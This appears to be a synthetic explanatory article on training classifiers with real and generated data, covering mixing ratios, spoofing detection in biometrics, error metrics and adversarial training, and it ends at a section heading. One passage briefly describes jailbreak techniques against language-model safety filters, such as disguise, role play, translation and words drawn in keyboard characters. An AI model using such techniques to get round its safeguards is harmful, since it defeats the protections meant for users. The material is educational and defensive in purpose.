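# Training classifiers on real and generated data: effects on errors, robustness and the detection of spoofing

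## What does it mean to train a classifier on real and generated data?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, healthy and diseased tissue, or a live eye and a photograph of one. It learns its sorting rules from a training set, a collection of examples labeled with the right answers. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until a loss function (a measure of how wrong its answers are) becomes small. How well the classifier then works on new, unlabeled inputs depends a great deal on the training set. For some jobs, such as guarding a border gate or reading scans of an uncommon disease, there are too few real examples. Developers can then add generated data, which comes from a generative model or a simulator instead of a camera, a microphone or a human writer.

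Developers simply pool the real and generated examples and train as before, sometimes giving the generated ones a smaller weight in the loss. The share or weight of generated examples relative to real ones is the mixing ratio. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) say that the generated data help if L(augmented) < L(base), where L(base) is the error of a classifier trained on the real data alone and L(augmented) is its error after the generated data are added. Both are errors on the inputs the classifier will meet in use. Generated data differ statistically from those inputs, and if this distribution gap is wide, adding them can easily increase the error.

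A classifier usually outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which the system rejects an input. In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting fake faces shown to a camera, the researchers choose the threshold on a separate development set and fix it before using the test data. This is good practice because choosing the threshold after seeing the test results can make almost any detector look better than it is.

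### Where generated examples come from

The generator is the model that makes the examples. According to Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023) in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, an image generator usually takes random points, for instance from a Gaussian distribution, and maps them through a neural network so that the resulting images follow the distribution of the real data.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise z into a picture G(z). The discriminator is a classifier that receives both real and generated pictures. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) defines its output D(x) as the probability that picture x came from the real data. Training adjusts the discriminator to bring D(G(z)) towards 0 and the generator to bring it towards 1. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the pair to a counterfeiter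 and the police. A well-known weakness of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only part of the variety in the real data.

To build a diffusion model, developers add noise to real pictures in many small steps and train a network to remove it. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. A speech synthesiser turns text into audio, and many synthesisers can also reproduce a particular person's voice from a short recording. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text from what precedes it, guided by a written instruction called a prompt. Some generators are much simpler. For identity cards, adding the noise pattern of a screen or printer to a clean template can be enough to imitate a photographed copy.

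Any generator may leave a generator trace, a pattern that appears in everything it makes but not in real data. A classifier may detect this pattern and come to rely on it, even when people miss it.

### Why real examples run short

Images of iris attacks are scarce partly because someone has to make the glass eye, printout or textured contact lens before it can be photographed. In *A Multi-domain Image Translative Diffusion StyleGAN for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, Yadav and Ross (2025) attribute the shortage to the difficulty of constructing and imaging these objects. Networks with millions of parameters have to learn from collections as small as the one behind *VISER* (2026), a study of the same problem, which holds 57 images of artificial eyes, 83 of textured contact lenses and 91 of printouts.

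Unseen attacks are an even harder problem, because the training data has no examples of them, and the number of possible kinds is unlimited. ISO and IEC, which jointly issue the standards for testing detectors of biometric fakes, use fingerprints as an example (ISO/IEC, 2023). A fake finger could be made from any material that can hold a ridge pattern. The material's age, thickness, moisture and mixture all affect the detector, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of recipes. A proper statistical test would require presenting fakes to the detector hundreds of thousands of times, and its error rates would still not apply to the next batch of materials.

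Privacy is another reason to train on generated data. European data protection law puts biometric data in a special category with strict rules, and *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) also cites Illinois's biometric privacy act as a legal constraint. Boutros and colleagues note that the creators of two widely used face collections, VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M, have withdrawn them. MS-Celeb-1M held ten million images of 100,000 people. Medical images are both private and scarce, and this scarcity also affects the generators meant to relieve it. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) points out that a generator trained on few images tends to overfit, that is, to fit those images too closely and miss the variety behind them.

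The rare class can be the genuine examples rather than the attacks, as with identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) finds that forgeries are abundant and genuine documents scarce, because hardly anybody may share pictures of real passports. Of the nine public datasets or dataset families in its audit, one contains material from real documents, and that material is only small patches cut from Spanish cards belonging to 30 people.

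### Three uses of generated data

Developers may want to enlarge every class. Yadav and Ross, for instance, generated 7,780 pictures each of bona fide (genuine) eyes, printed eyes and eyes with cosmetic lenses. Adding these to one of their real training sets, which has 3,218 pictures, gives a mixing ratio of about seven generated pictures to one real.

They may instead want to add examples only to a rare class. Older methods repeated the rare examples or interpolated between them. A generator can in principle do better if it has learned something about the rare class that the training set does not contain. Kulynych and colleagues describe medical research that used a diffusion model to generate images with a given diagnosis for demographic groups that had few labelled examples.

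The remaining use is to produce attacks, more to add new kinds than to add numbers. *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation* (2025) proposes using generated fake fingerprints to prepare detectors for fakes outside their training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gave a language model descriptions of known tricks for extracting forbidden answers from chatbots and asked it for new ones. Das and colleagues report a more aggressive method for identity cards, in which the generator is part of the training loop and keeps producing new distortions as the detector learns. These uses overlap, since a generated attack often also adds to a rare class.

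### Stand-ins and specimens

Generated training data can be a substitute for a real attack or an actual example of one. When someone holds a printed picture of an eye up to the camera at a gate, the classifier receives a photograph of ink on paper. A generated image of a printed eye is a substitute, since it was never printed or photographed, and it helps only to the extent that it reproduces the effects of printing and photography. A cloned voice can be an actual example, because a fraudster who telephones a bank uses a speech synthesiser, and a developer can produce the same kind of attack by running the same synthesiser.

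Whether a generator trace is a flaw depends on whether the generated sample is a stand-in for real data or a specimen of the attack itself. In a stand-in for a photograph of a printed eye, the trace is an error, because no real printed eye will have it. In a specimen of cloned speech, the trace is legitimate evidence, because the attacker's audio will have it too, at least as long as the attacker uses the same synthesiser or a similar one. In the bona fide class, a generated picture of a genuine eye can only be a stand-in, and generated speech labelled "genuine" would train a detector of cloned voices to accept the synthetic speech it is supposed to reject.

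Whether a generated example is a specimen of an attack or a stand-in for real data depends on the attack, so you can't tell from the example alone. The collection in *VISER* includes 89 generated iris images, alongside printouts and artificial eyes, as attacks for a detector to catch, whereas Yadav and Ross use generated eyes as substitutes for photographs. A generated passport picture is a specimen if the fraudster uploads the file, and a stand-in if the fraudster prints it and holds it up to a webcam. Das and colleagues accounted for this difference in their test set by using generative editing to replace the text and portraits in document templates, printing the results on plastic cards and photographing 140 such cards with four devices. The distinction is least clear for text, because some attackers have a language model write the malicious request and many others type their own. A generated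 request is a specimen of the first kind of attack and a stand-in for the second.

### Three ways to fool a classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier err. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss, and a person may not notice the change. An attacker without full access can send the classifier trial inputs and observe its outputs. Recent methods of this kind typically succeed with fewer than a thousand queries, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the American standards institute.

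Spoofing means presenting a fake so that a system accepts it as genuine. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts the fake in front of the sensor, using a mask, a print or a patterned lens. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a doctored image into the data stream. In the second half of 2020, according to NIST, the American identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits.

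The third method works through language. A safety filter is a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round such safeguards, using techniques such as disguise, role play or translation. NIST mentions one in which the attacker draws the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. To succeed, the prompt must get past the filter and still be clear enough for the model behind it to give a useful answer.

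Terminology is unsettled. NIST classes masks, deepfakes and computed perturbations together as "evasion", while ISO/IEC use the term "presentation attacks". Some attacks are hybrids, such as printed spectacle frames with a pattern computed to defeat face recognition. Still, masks, deepfakes and computed perturbations deserve separate names, because a classifier that resists one may not resist the others. Real attackers also often use cruder methods than the research literature suggests. NIST cites a study of 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector was unsure. The 100 adversarial examples among them relied on cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

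### How to count the errors

In this example, a classifier scores 1,000 bona fide samples and 100 attacks. It gives more suspicious samples higher scores and flags every sample that scores at or above the threshold. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Bona fide samples wrongly flagged | Attacks caught | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 (0.2%) | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| 0.80 | 10 (1%) | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
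| 0.50 | 60 (6%) | 94 (94%) | 6 (6%) |
| 0.30 | 200 (20%) | 99 (99%) | 1 (1%) |

The false detection rate is the share of bona fide samples wrongly flagged, and the true detection rate is the share of attacks caught. At the threshold of 0.80, the classifier flags ten in a thousand bona fide samples, so its false detection rate is 1%, and its true detection rate is 80%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false detection rate equals the share of attacks missed, here 6%. ISO/IEC call the share of attacks missed the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the false detection rate the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER).

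Plain accuracy would be a poor measure of the classifier. At 0.80 it is right about 1,070 of the 1,100 samples, or 97%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 91% while detecting no attacks. Attacks at a real gate are far rarer than one in eleven, which makes accuracy even less informative there.

The equal error rate misleads more subtly, because it describes performance at a threshold that perhaps nobody would use. A bank that can tolerate only 1% of attacks getting through must choose the 0.30 threshold in the table, and will then turn away a fifth of its honest customers, even though the equal error rate is 6%. Real cases can be much worse. When Das and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-5 on their forged cards, its equal error rate was 13.77%, but at the threshold that let through 1% of the attacks it rejected 78% of the genuine documents. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an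 Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) warns that a method with a low equal error rate may also miss many attacks once the threshold is strict about false alarms. Results reported "at 1%" can therefore refer to either kind of error. Yadav and Ross fix the false alarms at 1% and report attacks caught, while Das and colleagues fix the missed attacks at 1% and report false alarms.

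An average detection rate can hide a classifier's failure on one kind of attack. Suppose the 100 attacks in the example were 80 printed eyes and 20 glass ones. A true detection rate of 80% could then mean that the classifier catches every printed eye and no glass ones, and an attacker who discovers this will use a glass eye. ISO/IEC give a similar case with ten kinds of attack, where a system that detects 90% overall but always misses one kind is less secure than a system that detects 85% of each. They therefore want a separate error rate for each kind.

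The usual measure of robustness to adversarial perturbations is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker changes them within a stated limit, such as a maximum change per pixel. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly, and 60 remain correct after the attack, its robust accuracy is 60%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the limit and the strength of the attack.

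Small test sets make all these rates imprecise. Das and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini, at its default threshold, raised no false alarms on 136 genuine documents, but the 95% confidence interval for its true false-alarm rate still extends to 2.68%. Safety filters need much more precise measurement because nearly all of their traffic is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a filter that refuses 0.05% of production queries. At that rate, a test on 1,000 bona fide samples would produce an average of 0.5 refusals.

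## Why can generated data help at all, and how much of it is too much?

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on 200 labelled scans of a rare tumour, uses it to make 2,000 more, and trains a classifier on all 2,200. The new scans add no information about the tumour, because they are computed from the original 200 and random numbers. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that anything computed from a data set and chance alone cannot contain more information about the world than the data set did. Yet training on such a mixture of real and generated data does sometimes lower a classifier's error.

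The inequality limits how much information the data contain, but a classifier's error also depends on how well training uses that information. A network with millions of parameters trained on 200 scans will fit many accidental patterns, such as a smudge that happens to appear on three of the tumour scans. Anything that discourages this can lower the error without adding information. Physicists faced the same puzzle when they trained GANs on the output of slow simulations and then drew more events from the GAN than they had trained it on. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (Watts and Crow, 2024) shows that the larger sample can improve statistical significance although its information content stays the same. It does not improve the resolution of the measured variables.

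### Where a gain can come from

One source of gain is smoothing. Statisticians split a model's error into variance, the part that comes from the luck of which examples were in the training set, and bias, the part that would remain on average over many training sets. A generator has assumptions built into it, for instance that if two tumour shapes occur, the shapes between them occur too. Training on its output passes these assumptions to the classifier, which then depends less on individual real examples. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) gives this explanation for generators trained on the same data as the final estimate: the generator acts as a regularised estimator, trading variance for bias. (Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training set too closely.)

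A small invented example has most of the features of the real problem. A researcher wants to estimate the average width of a lesion. The average of the real measurements is unbiased and has an expected squared error of 1. A generator supplies another average, which is off by a fixed amount b. If the researcher gives weight λ to the generator's average and 1 − λ to the real one, the expected squared error of the blend is (1 − λ)² + λ²b², where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias.

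| Weight λ on the generator | Error if b = 0 | Error if b = 1 | Error if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

With b = 1, an even blend halves the error, although the generator alone is no better than the measurements alone. With b = 2, giving the generator a small weight still helps, but an even blend is worse than using the measurements alone. Giving the generator all the weight is best only if it is exact. The example somewhat overstates the benefit of blending because it treats the generator's error as independent of the measurements. A generator trained on those same measurements would share some of their random error, so the gain would be smaller.

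Generated data can have a smoothing effect even if the generator has learned nothing about the task. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, found that adding data unrelated to the real data can reduce the test error. They trace this to Stein's paradox. When three or more averages are estimated at once, pulling all the estimates towards almost any fixed point can lower the total expected error. So a lower error after adding generated data is weak evidence that the generator has learned what a tumour looks like. An ordinary regulariser might reduce the error as much, and a fair experiment would include one for comparison. Jain and his coauthors also found that the benefit depends on choosing the weight of the added data well.

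Smoothing can achieve only so much. An error bound in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) shrinks like log(m)/√m, where m is the number of real examples, whether the number of generated examples is zero, proportional to m, or the best possible. If the bound reflects the true error, generated data can lower the error for a given m but not make it fall faster as m grows. Drawing more samples from the same generator also stops helping at some point. The work on time series separates the error into two parts. More generated samples remove the sampling part, but they leave a floor set by the generator's own bias and by the uncertainty that comes from its finite training set.

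A second source of gain is outside knowledge, which mostly resolves the puzzle in this case. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) stresses that the data processing inequality applies only to a closed pipeline. A simulator adds physics, a person who throws out bad samples adds judgment, and a diffusion model trained on a huge public image collection adds whatever it learned there, none of which was in the hospital's 200 scans.

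*Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (Trabucco, Wani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much outside material can matter. The study tested object detection, in which a network both locates and names the objects in a picture, on 80 kinds of object from four public collections, with between 32 and 512 real training images. A large pretrained diffusion model made additional pictures from captions of the real training images. In another version, the model also followed edge outlines traced from those images, which usually worked less well than captions alone. The largest gains came when the captions and outlines were taken from a bigger pool of real images that the detector never saw. This raised the average score by 84% in the smallest training sets. Part of that gain came from more real data, because information from the larger pool reached the detector indirectly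 through the captions and outlines.

The last way generated data can help is by balancing the classes. When one class is rare, a classifier can reach a low average loss while nearly ignoring it, and adding generated examples of that class increases the loss from ignoring it. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) analyses this for any generator. The extra error consists of an ordinary estimation error plus a term that depends on the total variation distance between generated and true examples of the rare class, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. Developers can also restore balance without a generator, by repeating rare examples or discarding common ones, so a generator should get credit only for what it adds beyond these simpler methods. The same analysis gives broadly similar guarantees for discarding, with an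 effective sample size that depends on how many common examples remain.

Balancing classes with poor synthetic examples introduces bias. In *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimate how much the generator distorts the loss on the common class, where real examples are plentiful, and use that estimate to correct the loss on the rare class. This works if the generator distorts both classes in about the same way, which is hard to check with few rare examples. In their data analyses, the correction helped most when the distortion was large.

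### The U-shaped error curve

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, worked out the trade-off between variance and bias for mixtures of real and generated data. Their classifier minimises a mixed loss:

(1 − λ) × (average loss on the N real examples) + λ × (expected loss on generated data)

The weight λ runs from 0, for real data alone, to 1, for generated data alone. The second part of the formula is an expected loss, as if the generator had already produced infinitely many examples, so it leaves out the sampling noise of a finite generated set. The reason for this simplification is that the standard theory led to an all-or-nothing rule, under which it is best to use no generated data if the distribution gap exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/√N, and as much as possible if the gap is below it. Experiments often show that the best amount is somewhere in between.

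They first study kernel regression, a method that predicts a number for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. There is a true function to learn, noise of variance σ² in the real labels, and a generator that has a somewhat different function in place of the true one. D measures the discrepancy between the two functions. Another number, r, describes how quickly the kernel's components die away, and a larger r roughly means smoother functions. With M generated examples and ρ = M/N for the mixing ratio, the test error is at most a constant times

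(D + σ²)/(Nρ²) + D × ρ^(2 − 1/(4r))

The first term is mainly variance. It falls as the ratio rises, because the generated data make the fit less sensitive to noise in the real labels. The second term is the bias from pulling the fit towards the generator's function. It rises with the ratio, and the sum of the two terms is a U-shaped curve.

To find its lowest point, set the derivative with respect to ρ to zero. This makes ρ^(4 − 1/(4r)) proportional to (D + σ²)/(ND). Taking the root and multiplying by N gives the best number of generated examples:

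M* ≈ (1 + σ²/D)^(4r/(16r − 1)) × N^((12r − 1)/(16r − 1))

The formula printed in the paper has 16r + 1 and 12r + 1 where this one has minus signs. The printed version does not follow from the error bound above it, and the proof in the appendix supports the bound, so the mistake is almost certainly in the last step. Correcting it changes the results only moderately. For r = 2 and N = 10,000, the corrected exponents are 8/31 and 23/31, which give about 1,110 generated examples when σ²/D = 1 and about 3,050 when σ²/D = 100. The printed version gives 1,270 and 3,280. All these figures are multiplied by an unstated constant, so comparisons between them are more informative than the figures themselves.

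Reducing the discrepancy a hundredfold, from σ²/D = 1 to σ²/D = 100, raises the best number of generated examples less than threefold. With 100 real examples, the formula gives about 36 generated examples in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the best ratio of generated to real examples is more than three times as high as with 10,000 real ones. Generated data should therefore make up a larger share of the training set when real data are scarce.

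As the ratio goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity, but a real classifier trained only on real data has a finite error. The formula therefore always gives a positive amount of generated data. Even if the generator is very poor and D is very large, the result is about 930 examples in the case above. A developer can use the formula to estimate how much generated data to add, but not to decide whether to add any, which the cruder all-or-nothing rule at least attempts to settle.

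Shidani and colleagues then prove a more general bound that covers many kinds of model. It uses the Wasserstein distance to measure the gap between the real and generated distributions. This distance is roughly the least effort needed to move one distribution's probability until it matches the other's. The best λ is again between the extremes, unless the two distributions coincide. In that case the best λ is 1, and the developer should generate as much as possible, because a perfect generator can supply far more data than the N real examples, and of the same quality. A generator trained only on those N examples could match the real distribution only by luck. In a simulation with 15 data points, the error kept falling as generated data got more weight when the generator matched the true function, but followed a U-shaped curve when the two differed.

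### Tests on photographs and brain scans

The first image test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier was a small network trained on 500 real images plus images from a diffusion model, which had been trained on other CIFAR-10 images. The largest mixes had at least five generated images per real one. Shidani and colleagues report training the generator on 50,000 images, which seems inconsistent with their description of separate subsets, since the official training set has only 50,000 images in total. They deliberately degraded the generator to widen the gap between the real and generated distributions. More real images helped throughout. Adding generated images kept raising accuracy when they came from the best generator, but accuracy levelled off or fell with the worse ones.

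The second test, which is closer to practice, was to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain MRI scans, which amounts to classifying each point of the image. The team trained on 100 real scans, or about 4,500 slices, and validated on 20 others. They varied the ratio from 0.25 to 8 generated slices per real one. The validation loss followed a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point near a ratio of 2. Stopping the diffusion model early made its images noisier, and noisier images gave a sharper U and a lower best ratio. The team ran each setting with three random seeds.

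In both tests the generator was trained on far more real data than the classifier was. The MRI collection held over 200,000 scans from two organisations, and the generator was trained on the remaining scans from one of them. So these experiments support the U-shaped curve, but they don't show that a hospital with only 100 scans could get the same gain, because part of the gain presumably came from training the generator on other patients' scans.

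The team also tried to predict the best MRI ratio from measured properties of the images. On raw pixel values the calculation gave 1.958, very close to the observed 2. After they rescaled the images to unit variance, a routine step that leaves the pictures essentially the same, it gave 0.12. They list this sensitivity as a limitation, and it is a serious one because the prediction was meant to replace trial and error, which had taken about 222 GPU-hours for eight mixtures. The experiments support their rule of thumb, between one and two generated examples per real one, more than the formula does.

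### How much was too much elsewhere

The best ratio varied widely in other experiments. The clearest U-shaped error curve comes from *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), in which a network counts plant branches in pictures. The researchers tried thirty ratios. The average counting error was 1.069 with real data alone and 0.988 with seven generated images per real one, a reduction of 7.6%. The error was nearly constant between 7 and 18 generated images per real one, and beyond about 22 it was higher than with real data alone. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), which used computer-rendered pictures, the best ratio was much lower, at about 60 to 80 generated images per 100 real ones.

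The safe amount of generated data seems to be even lower for tables of medical measurements. De Souza and Zanchettin (2025), in *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples*, ran about 18,000 experiments on six such datasets, with seven generators and twelve prediction methods. The models predicted quantities such as body fat, so the results measure the size of the error, not the share of wrong labels. Adding 22.7% generated data left the error close to that of real data alone, and adding 45.4% was mostly harmless. At 68.2%, many models began to drift from the baseline, and at 90.9% they typically got worse. The decline was most likely when the generated records were unfiltered. Their method sorts the real records by difficulty, trains a generator on each group, and then removes the generated records that are hard to learn. This produced a smaller dataset and an error 4.8% lower than plain generation.

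Some studies find no useful amount of generated data. *Task-Conditioned Synthetic Data Generation for Improving Machine Learning Performance in Agricultural Prediction* (2026) tested mixed sets for predicting crop types and yields, and raising the generated share made the results worse for every standard generator in the comparison. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports limited gains at ratios from 1 to 10 and offers a plausible reason. Classifiers recognised a higher share of the generated images than of matching real ones. Images this easy to recognise lie well inside their class, so a classifier learns little from them about where the class ends.

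A small test set can hide how accuracy changes with the ratio of generated to real data. *Glioma IDH Classification via CVAE* (2026) describes classifiers that identify a mutation in brain tumours from the light their tissue scatters. For most methods, accuracy barely changed between ratios of 0.5 and 3. One neural network ranged from 67.8% to 78.0%, against 71.2% with real data alone. But the test set had only 59 slides, so its best and worst results differ by only six slides.

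Experiments that vary the ratio of generated to real data also tend to change other things. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026), a study of removing personal details from animal health records, kept all 1,249 real notes and added generated ones until these made up 89% of the training set. The set was then more than nine times as large, and with a fixed number of passes through the data, the model also received more than nine times as many updates. A gain could therefore come from the longer training. The quality of generated data can also vary with its quantity. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026), on recognising rare diseases from children's faces, accuracy typically peaked at 6,000 to 8,000 generated images and often fell at 10,000. But the team ranked its images by similarity, so the last few thousand were also the least representative.

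The most important of these confusions is between the number of generated examples and their weight. If a developer pools ten generated examples with each real one, the generated examples account for ten elevenths of the loss. Trabucco and colleagues separated number from weight in their standard setting by giving each training image an even chance of being real or generated, however many generated images there were. With the weight fixed, results on one of their collections kept improving up to ten generated images per real one, the most they tried. This is consistent with the theory, because Shidani and colleagues' formula for M* concerns weight. It assumes an infinite supply of generated examples and uses M only to set their influence, so it leaves out the sampling noise that more variety at a constant weight reduces.

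This may also partly explain why studies of adversarial perturbations can report gains from millions of generated images, at ratios far above those at which other mixtures fail. For a developer, it suggests first choosing the weight by comparing errors on real validation data at several values, and then generating data until the error levels off.

### Mixing the data or training in two stages

Developers can also use the two kinds of data one after the other. They first train the network on generated data and then continue on real data alone, a step called fine-tuning. The generated examples then influence only the network's state at the start of fine-tuning, and every later change comes from real examples.

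Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025), in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, trained 1,800 networks to compare this with ordinary pooling. They used three designs: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (which passes small filters over the picture) and a vision transformer (which treats the picture as a sequence of patches). Each of three datasets paired real photographs with a different kind of image: diffusion-model images, computer-drawn Lego bricks or quick black-and-white sketches. For each pair, they tested eleven mixtures, from all real to all generated, and kept the total number of images the same, so every generated image replaced a real one.

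Fine-tuning won in 69 of the 81 mixed settings, averaged over ten repetitions. Its lead was largest where real data were scarcest. In the CIFAR-10 test with 90% generated images, the vision transformer was about twice as accurate after fine-tuning as after pooling. The convolutional network with the sketches was the exception and did better with pooling throughout. Wachter and colleagues suspect that training on bare black lines turned the network's first filters into crude edge detectors, and that later training on photographs could not correct them. This explanation fits the result, but they did not test it separately.

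More real data helped in every setting, and the first 10% helped most. This is consistent with the U-shaped curve, because here generated examples replaced real ones. Generated data alone were a poor substitute. The convolutional network scored 64% on real CIFAR-10 photographs after training on real ones, but only 14% after training on generated ones, and guessing would score 10%. The networks were deliberately basic, so better training methods might narrow the gap.

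### When mixing shifts the classes

Generated data can also do harm by changing how common each class is. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) wanted to detect attacks in network traffic without training the classifier on the original records, which may be legal evidence or contain personal information. They trained a generator on recorded connections, then trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to label each connection as benign or malicious. They compared classifiers trained on real, generated and mixed data by testing each on real traffic.

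They measure performance with the macro F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the true detection rate), and is high only when both are high. The macro version averages the F1 scores of the attack and benign classes, which avoids the weakness of plain accuracy when attacks are rare.

| Dataset | Features per connection | Real data only | Generated data only | Mixed |
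|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

On CICIDS2017, Vela and Pellicer's main dataset of about 2.8 million records, generated data alone came within 0.01 of real data, while the mixture fell to 0.87. They attribute the drop to the class proportions. Benign traffic made up about 60% of the generated training set but about 78% of the mixture. A classifier trained on a larger share of benign examples gives doubtful connections a lower attack score, so it misses more attacks if the decision threshold stays the same.

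As a remedy, Vela and Pellicer recommend treating the combined set as a new dataset and setting quotas for each class in it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 real connections, 8,000 of them benign, and wants to add 10,000 generated ones. If 60% of the generated connections are benign, the combined set will be 70% benign. To bring that down to 60%, the developer has to generate 4,000 benign connections and 6,000 attacks. Vela and Pellicer did not rerun the mixture with such quotas, so it is unknown whether they would recover the lost accuracy.

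The overall class proportions are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the generated part of the mixture was 60% benign, like the generated set used on its own, then the real part must have been more than 78% benign for the mixture to average 78%. Yet the classifier trained on real data alone scored 0.97, so a large benign majority evidently did not do much harm there.

The difference in class balance between the real and generated parts may matter more. Attacks would have been much more common among the generated records than among the real ones, so a classifier could have learned to treat traces of the generator as a sign of an attack and their absence as a sign of harmless traffic. Real test traffic never has these traces. This is conjecture, but if it is right, it changes the remedy, because class quotas for the combined set can leave the two parts as unequal as before or make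 them more so. Wachter and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both parts the same class balance.

The other two datasets show the opposite pattern. On both, the mixture did as well as real data alone, and generated data alone failed badly. On UNSW-NB15 the classifier trained on generated records caught only 20% of the attacks. On Kitsune it caught all of them, but only 22% of its alarms were correct. Given its accuracy of 26%, it must have flagged more than nine in ten benign connections. Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to the number of features and suggest that generated data work best with at least 30 numeric features. But UNSW-NB15 has 45 features, though perhaps not all are numeric, and three datasets are too few to establish such a limit. The results do show that adding real examples can make a mixture work even when its generated part is nearly useless by itself, and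 that mixing does not generally harm this kind of classifier.

The canola study has a cleaner test of proportions, with branch counts instead of classes. The researchers kept the number of generated images at 18,000 and changed only how often each branch count occurred among them, in ten steps from equal frequencies to the frequencies in the real data. The lowest error among these steps was 0.927, one step short of the real frequencies. Smoothing the real frequencies slightly, so that rare counts appeared more often, lowered the error to 0.912. Changing only the mixing ratio had given an error of 0.988 at best.

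## How much does generated data harden an image classifier against adversarial perturbations?

An ordinary image classifier can be very accurate and still have no resistance to adversarial perturbations. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes for comparison an undefended network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A change of this size, written as 8/255, is hard to see. Training against such attacks raises robust accuracy to about 55%, and adding generated images to the training data has raised it above 70%.

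### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, the developer attacks every training picture before the network learns from it. The aim is to find the network settings θ that achieve

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f the network, L the loss, and δ a perturbation that changes no colour value by more than 8/255. The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one picture. The minimum outside represents training, which adjusts the network to make these worst-case losses low.

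Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random perturbation within the limit. At each step, it calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves the value by 2/255 in that direction, and cuts any total change above 8/255 back to 8/255. After ten steps, the network trains on the result. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that this takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

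Most recent work uses a variant called TRADES, which splits the loss in two:

L(f(x), y) + β × maximum over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The term before the plus sign trains the network to classify clean pictures correctly. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's class probabilities move when the attacker changes the picture, and β sets the weight of this term. The KL term does not contain the label y, so pictures without labels can still be used to train the network to be stable.

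Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network for 400 epochs (passes through the data) on the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 training images. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 54% around the 91st epoch and fell to 45% by the end, while the training loss approached zero. The network had memorised the training images and learned to withstand attacks on those. Developers therefore usually keep the version that did best on a validation set.

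The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some with access to the network's internals and some without. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. This gives an upper estimate of robustness, since a better attack could only lower the figure. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, therefore invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular defence. Such attacks lowered the score of one entry, MeanSparse, from 75.28% to 73.10%, and that of another from 71.28% to 64.20%. The leaderboard shows corrections of at most 0.13 points for networks made robust by plain adversarial training with generated images.

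### Why robustness needs more data

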